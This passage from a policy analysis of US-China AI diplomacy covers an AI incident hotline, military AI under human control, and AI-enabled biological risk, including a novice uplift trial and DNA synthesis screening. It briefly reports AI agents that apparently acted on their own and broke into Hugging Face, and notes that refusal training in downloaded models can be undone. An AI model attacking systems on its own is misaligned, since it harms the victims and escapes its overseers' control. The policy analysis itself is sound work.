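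The channel also suits incidents in which an agent acts on its own much better than it suits spying by a state. When an agent acts on its own, the government whose company built it has a reason to explain what happened, much as a country has a reason to warn its neighbours about a reactor accident. After the 2025 espionage campaign, a call would have gone to the government that Anthropic had linked to the attack. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi did propose in September that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Three people briefed on the November preparations also told Reuters that other planned talks would deal with misuse. The two governments could plausibly cooperate against criminals or terrorists, as they did in Resolution 1540, but it's hard to see how a hotline would help with spying by either of them.

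### What the channel lacks

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) raised this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* as soon as they announced the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count. In mid-November the governments still had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

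A more basic problem is that the US government may not know about an incident. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The companies promised in the White House Accord to find and fix safety problems, but not to tell a regulator about them by any deadline. The Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

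State laws only partly fill this gap. Under California's law, developers generally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, which is far too long a delay for a hotline. The law also defines such incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count.

The July attack shows why speed matters. The agents started on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Washington could not have told Beijing with any confidence during those nine days that nobody had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries about a similar case.

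Governments also need people who can check what companies tell them. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government can order companies to cooperate, but it has no central testing body and divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private institutes that have no authority to inspect a company's models.

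Even with all this in place, a government might choose not to use the channel, because a warning about a runaway agent also reveals what a company's models can do and how its safeguards failed. Alerts therefore involve a small version of the transparency-security trade-off. The convention on nuclear accidents has a similar weakness, but neighbouring countries can detect radiation themselves. They have no comparable way to detect a runaway agent before it attacks something.

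### Human control of military AI

The November understanding is even less substantial. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule is broader because it covers every military decision AI makes, not just those in major actions.

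No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the narrower rule that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

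TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This would be difficult even with good will, because a drone strike may look the same from outside whether a person or a program approved it. In September the US secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The understanding allows AI to assist people, so these plans don't contradict it, but each approval is likely to become less meaningful as commanders have more decisions to approve.

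### A new hotline or more talk

People who see the channel as a first step can cite 1963, when the test ban followed the hotline within two months. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that the two countries can continue practical cooperation while they compete.

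But the analogy has a weak point. In 1963 the two sides already had a proposal for a partial test ban that each could verify from outside the other's territory. Today the detailed drafts of AI agreements come from private organisations and are much stricter than anything the two governments have discussed. If a serious incident made leaders want an agreement next year, they would have little text ready that both governments might sign.

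The recent history of these talks is also discouraging. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue under the next US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. More senior officials, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, lead the new dialogue, but it may depend just as much on who holds office.

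The United States and China continue to compete over AI. Four days before the Shenzhen summit, the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The next day the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which China also opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

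The channel can be useful if it prevents one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though the sceptics are probably right that it does not affect the race to build more powerful models. Better evidence of progress would be a published definition of an incident, named officials at each end and, above all, a government sending a warning even though it was embarrassing to do so.

### Why the two governments won't slow down

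Calls for stricter rules on AI grew in the weeks before the September summit, but the US government has given several reasons for refusing to slow development. Trump cited the race for AI when he told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." He also cited money, saying he was open to reasonable rules but not to destroying "trillions of dollars of value". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objects to international control in principle. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

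Bessent said that the attacks people see come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim doesn't fit the best-known cases. The hackers in the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach used Claude, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. The second claim is stronger, because defenders do need capable AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But the same argument would justify racing to build more capable AI after almost any incident, however serious.

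The American position isn't entirely fixed. At the same press conference, a day after rejecting global regulation, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. He made the announcement after a series of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

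China's stated position is softer. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, but in statements around the three summits Chinese officials asked for better governance and cooperation, not a pause. In May the foreign ministry presented faster progress as part of the goal, saying the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". Trump and Bessent both say China is behind the United States, so a joint slowdown could preserve the American lead. China is less likely to give this reason publicly. Yet Chinese officials have visited the country's AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, according to Lee and Hedlin. China may therefore be more willing to restrain its own companies than to accept a limit negotiated with Washington.

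## AI-enabled biological threats: which response is likelier

The United States and China could plausibly cooperate against terrorists who use AI, and the case for cooperation is strongest in biology, where a small group could do the most harm. There is no public record of a biological attack that used AI, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported none in February 2026. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project on its own.

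Militants already use chatbots. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, whose fighters used American and Chinese models, partly to design explosives. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that a serious biological incident might happen within a year. Others point out that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it, and that those who do seldom have the skills. AI matters mainly because it might supply those skills.

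### How much AI helps a beginner

The best evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use in gene therapy. Of the participants, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

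The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so and five without it.

| Share completing the central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or raising them to more than two and a half times what they were without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It gives some reassurance about the models of mid-2025 but doesn't show that they were no help.

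Unlike the main result, the smaller measures slightly favor the participants with AI. They did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

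The reasons AI helped so little matter for the future. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. But SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models will make fewer mistakes, though people will still have to do the laboratory work themselves.

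Tests on a computer look much more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. It also describes two earlier experiments, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant benefit from AI in planning an attack.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a test of 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 percent and beginners with AI scored 28 percent, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists. Beginners with AI scored lower than the models alone partly because they used older models, but probably also because they didn't get the best out of them.

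AI has therefore apparently reached the level at which the experts surveyed in 2025 expected the risk of a major human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold. But good test scores haven't yet translated into success in the laboratory, and the people who predicted the trial's results expected far too much of AI. The experts may have done the same and so overestimated the risk.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. They had not shown that the models would do so.

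Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial comparing the company's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Beginners wrote a plan on paper and did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material help, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion, and Reflection acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant.

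### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to make it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

American rules on nucleic acid screening have developed slowly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces them to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and private organisations began working on safeguards. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that screening became a condition of federal research money in April 2024. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that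 framework, and the replacement took 18 months.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, a government standards institute, will test the screening. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

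The policy exempts privately funded laboratories, an obvious gap. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other doubts among American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't apply abroad or cover the many machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

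Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make the Commerce Department require screening by gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from that June in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law.

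In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains why his industry is asking for regulation, which companies don't often do. Careful suppliers pay for screening and sometimes turn customers away, and they may lose orders to competitors that skip it. He also warns that AI can produce dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases, so screening will have to improve as well as be more widely used.

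Other governments are also moving toward screening DNA orders, though at different speeds. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. China's 2021 biosecurity law requires buyers to register certain biological agents and equipment but sets out no procedure for screening DNA orders. Some large Chinese suppliers have screened voluntarily as members of an international industry group.

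Common screening practices could spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. This incentive should work for large exporters but not for companies that sell only in their own country, and an attacker needs only one supplier with lax screening.

Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial of beginners, accepts that screening won't cover every supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also aims to keep would-be attackers from finding out which suppliers don't screen.

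### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can block dangerous questions and watch for suspicious accounts. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet people who want access to more advanced capabilities. These safeguards are imperfect, but a company that finds a weakness can fix it for every user at once.

None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training.

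Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3 to find out how much danger its own release would add to what was already available. This is a reasonable question for one company, but if every developer asks it, each new release can raise the baseline for the next, and the total danger may grow even though no single release adds much. One government cannot set the baseline alone, since an American law could not have stopped a Chinese company from releasing Kimi K3.

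### The Convention and Trump's AI proposal

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification among its subjects. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, and decisions still require consensus.

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system that every country could trust. This was a notable change for a government that had rejected the inspection protocol in 2001 and resisted talks on a binding replacement for most of the years since. He gave few details of how the system would work.

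AI could plausibly help verify compliance by comparing what governments declare with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images. It could do this for thousands of sites, which partly answers the American objection of 2001 that there were too many to inspect. But software would have as much trouble as a human inspector judging what the work is for. Governments would also have to agree on who builds the system. China and Russia would be very unlikely to accept an American model's results or give it their secret data.

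*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests protecting secrets during inspections of AI projects by using an AI inspector that reports only whether a site complies. If this also worked in biological laboratories, it would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security. The paper calls the idea speculative, and an accused government might not believe a verdict that the inspector can't explain.

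### Common fear and separate advantage

Screening has better prospects than inspection because governments would give up little. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists", even while the great powers compete. They compare this with the cooperation that kept nuclear material away from terrorists. They propose that governments track advanced chips, protect the files that contain the most capable models, and encourage AI companies to refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders.

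Rivals accepted Resolution 1540 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty because these rules mainly restrained others. A rule that every DNA supplier must screen its orders wouldn't require the United States or China to open a military laboratory or abandon a weapon. If either government secretly had a biological weapons programme, it could probably make its own DNA, so it could support the rule without giving up the programme.

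The proposal to track chips is less convincing for biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model trained on specialised biological data can design new viruses that infect bacteria, so an attacker may not need many chips. The proposal also treats China as both a partner and a target. One of its examples of smuggling is a company in Singapore that secretly sends chips on to China.

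Biotechnology has become part of the rivalry too. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in foreign biotechnology on security grounds. Its list includes vaccines and DNA sequencing, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* reports that China controls the key ingredients for 94 percent of the antibiotic amoxicillin, which American officials see as a danger in itself. Governments that fear depending on each other's medicines may be reluctant to coordinate their defences against disease.

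Even screening can expose secrets. Under the new American policy, screeners will report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI. A Chinese laboratory that buys from an American supplier may therefore reveal something about its research to American investigators, which Beijing is unlikely to want. Governments would also have to compare their lists of dangerous sequences, and a detailed list can show what a country's biodefence scientists are worried about. A common rule would probably have to leave the lists and the reporting to each country.

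Governments also want AI for their own protection. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in the autumn of 2026, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. A government that is counting on AI to develop vaccines will probably respond to an attack by restricting who can use the best models, while helping its own scientists use them more.

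Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments make a mistake when they give up AI safeguards to compete. Officials say safeguards would make their country lose its lead in AI, but the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. On that evidence, giving up safeguards gains a country a few months' advantage and makes dangerous capabilities easier for everyone to get. This is a good argument for restraint, but it is weaker as a prediction, because governments have often sacrificed a common interest for a short lead.

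### What investigators could prove

After an outbreak, governments would want to know whether someone caused it deliberately and whether AI made a difference, but either question could go unanswered for years.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks methods of tracing biological attacks have improved since the anthrax letters but aren't ready for the next attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire. It warns that AI could design agents that escape these methods, though AI could also help investigators. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. Governments would presumably want independent tests of the model before using its results to accuse anyone.

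| Evidence | What it could show | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen's genome | Which known strains it resembles, and sometimes signs of engineering | Who released it |
| A DNA supplier's records | Who ordered a sequence, and what the supplier checked | What the buyer did with it |
| An AI company's records | What a user asked and what the model answered | Whether the user needed the answer |

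The trial of beginners shows why the last gap is hard to close. If one of the four people who succeeded with AI had been a terrorist, the company's records would have contained weeks of incriminating questions. But nobody could have concluded from them that AI made the crime possible, because five people succeeded without it. Investigators would have to show that the model supplied something the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere, that it was correct and that the attacker used it.

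A lack of records would prove even less, since the attacker may have used a downloaded model. If the attacker had used tools from several companies, as Boko Haram did, a full account would require American and Chinese companies to hand over records to investigators in both countries. Without a suspect, searching those records would mostly turn up students and scientists asking ordinary questions about disease.

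Governments may act at home before they have good evidence, as the American order against two Anthropic models showed. A handful of alarming conversations could easily lead to a national measure. Persuading a rival government to accept blame, or to accept a new rule because of what AI had done, would take much more evidence.

### A hypothetical attack that police trace

Suppose a small extremist group releases a pathogen in an American city and kills two hundred people. Police arrest the members within two weeks. The group had acted without any government's help, buying DNA from a careless supplier and spending months asking an American company's chatbot for advice.

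In the first month, the United States would probably order the company to restrict the model or switch it off. Congress would take up the screening bills, and the health department would tighten its rules for laboratories. This prediction has a precedent in Japan, which banned sarin within weeks of the Tokyo attack. The UN Security Council might also act. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, it ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime.

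A law covering all American DNA suppliers looks very likely within two years, because the text exists and the industry wants it. Europe would probably finish its own rules, and friendly countries would coordinate theirs. It is less clear whether China and Russia would join. An agreement that included them would probably be a binding but loosely worded duty on every state to require screening, perhaps as an extension of Resolution 1540, with each state writing its own law. The chance of this within two years is perhaps about even. A treaty that lets inspectors into laboratories would be much less likely, because inspectors looking for state weapons programmes wouldn't have found this group.

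The main reason for caution is that the anthrax letters quickly led to American laws but didn't revive the inspection protocol. Screening would address the hypothetical attack much better than the protocol would have addressed the letters, and it costs governments less.

The prediction depends on all the great powers accepting that no state was behind the group. If American investigators suspected a foreign intelligence service, the response would look more like the one to Salisbury or NotPetya, with sanctions, expulsions and joint statements by allies. The prediction could also fail if the group had used a downloaded Chinese model, because American politicians would probably blame China for releasing it, and Beijing would have less reason to help write the new rule.

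### A hypothetical outbreak of disputed origin

Suppose a new virus appears in a large port city and kills a million people in a year. Some scientists think its genome looks engineered, and others disagree. The local government won't release the records of a nearby research laboratory. A rumour spreads that somebody designed the virus with AI, but no AI company finds a user conversation that proves it.

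In the first month of an AI-enabled outbreak, hardly anyone would be discussing AI. Governments would be closing borders, buying protective equipment and stopping companies from exporting it, as they did during COVID-19. They would also give their scientists every AI tool that might speed up a vaccine, so a proposal to restrict biological AI at that point would seem likely to delay the vaccine.

The next two years would also bring mostly national measures. Governments would spend more on vaccines and outbreak monitoring, and those that suspected a laboratory source would restrict similar research. They can keep adding restrictions for years. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than six years after COVID-19 appeared, the United States adopted a policy restricting dangerous experiments on pathogens and some research abroad.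 Talks on a new international agreement might begin within two years, but after COVID-19 governments did not decide to negotiate until December 2021. Any agreement would probably deal with sharing samples and medicines and include little about AI.

This prediction depends on how soon foreign scientists get the evidence. If the government of the country where the outbreak began gave them the earliest samples and the laboratory's records within a few weeks, they might establish the origin while other governments were still paying attention. If they proved a laboratory accident, that government would be in roughly the Soviet position after Chernobyl, with angry neighbours and a reason to promise better warnings. Proof of an attack by a small group would create a situation like the first case, but with a much larger death toll and stronger pressure for a common rule. However, a government that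 suspects its own laboratory has the most reason to withhold the records, and the samples can prove less the longer it does so.
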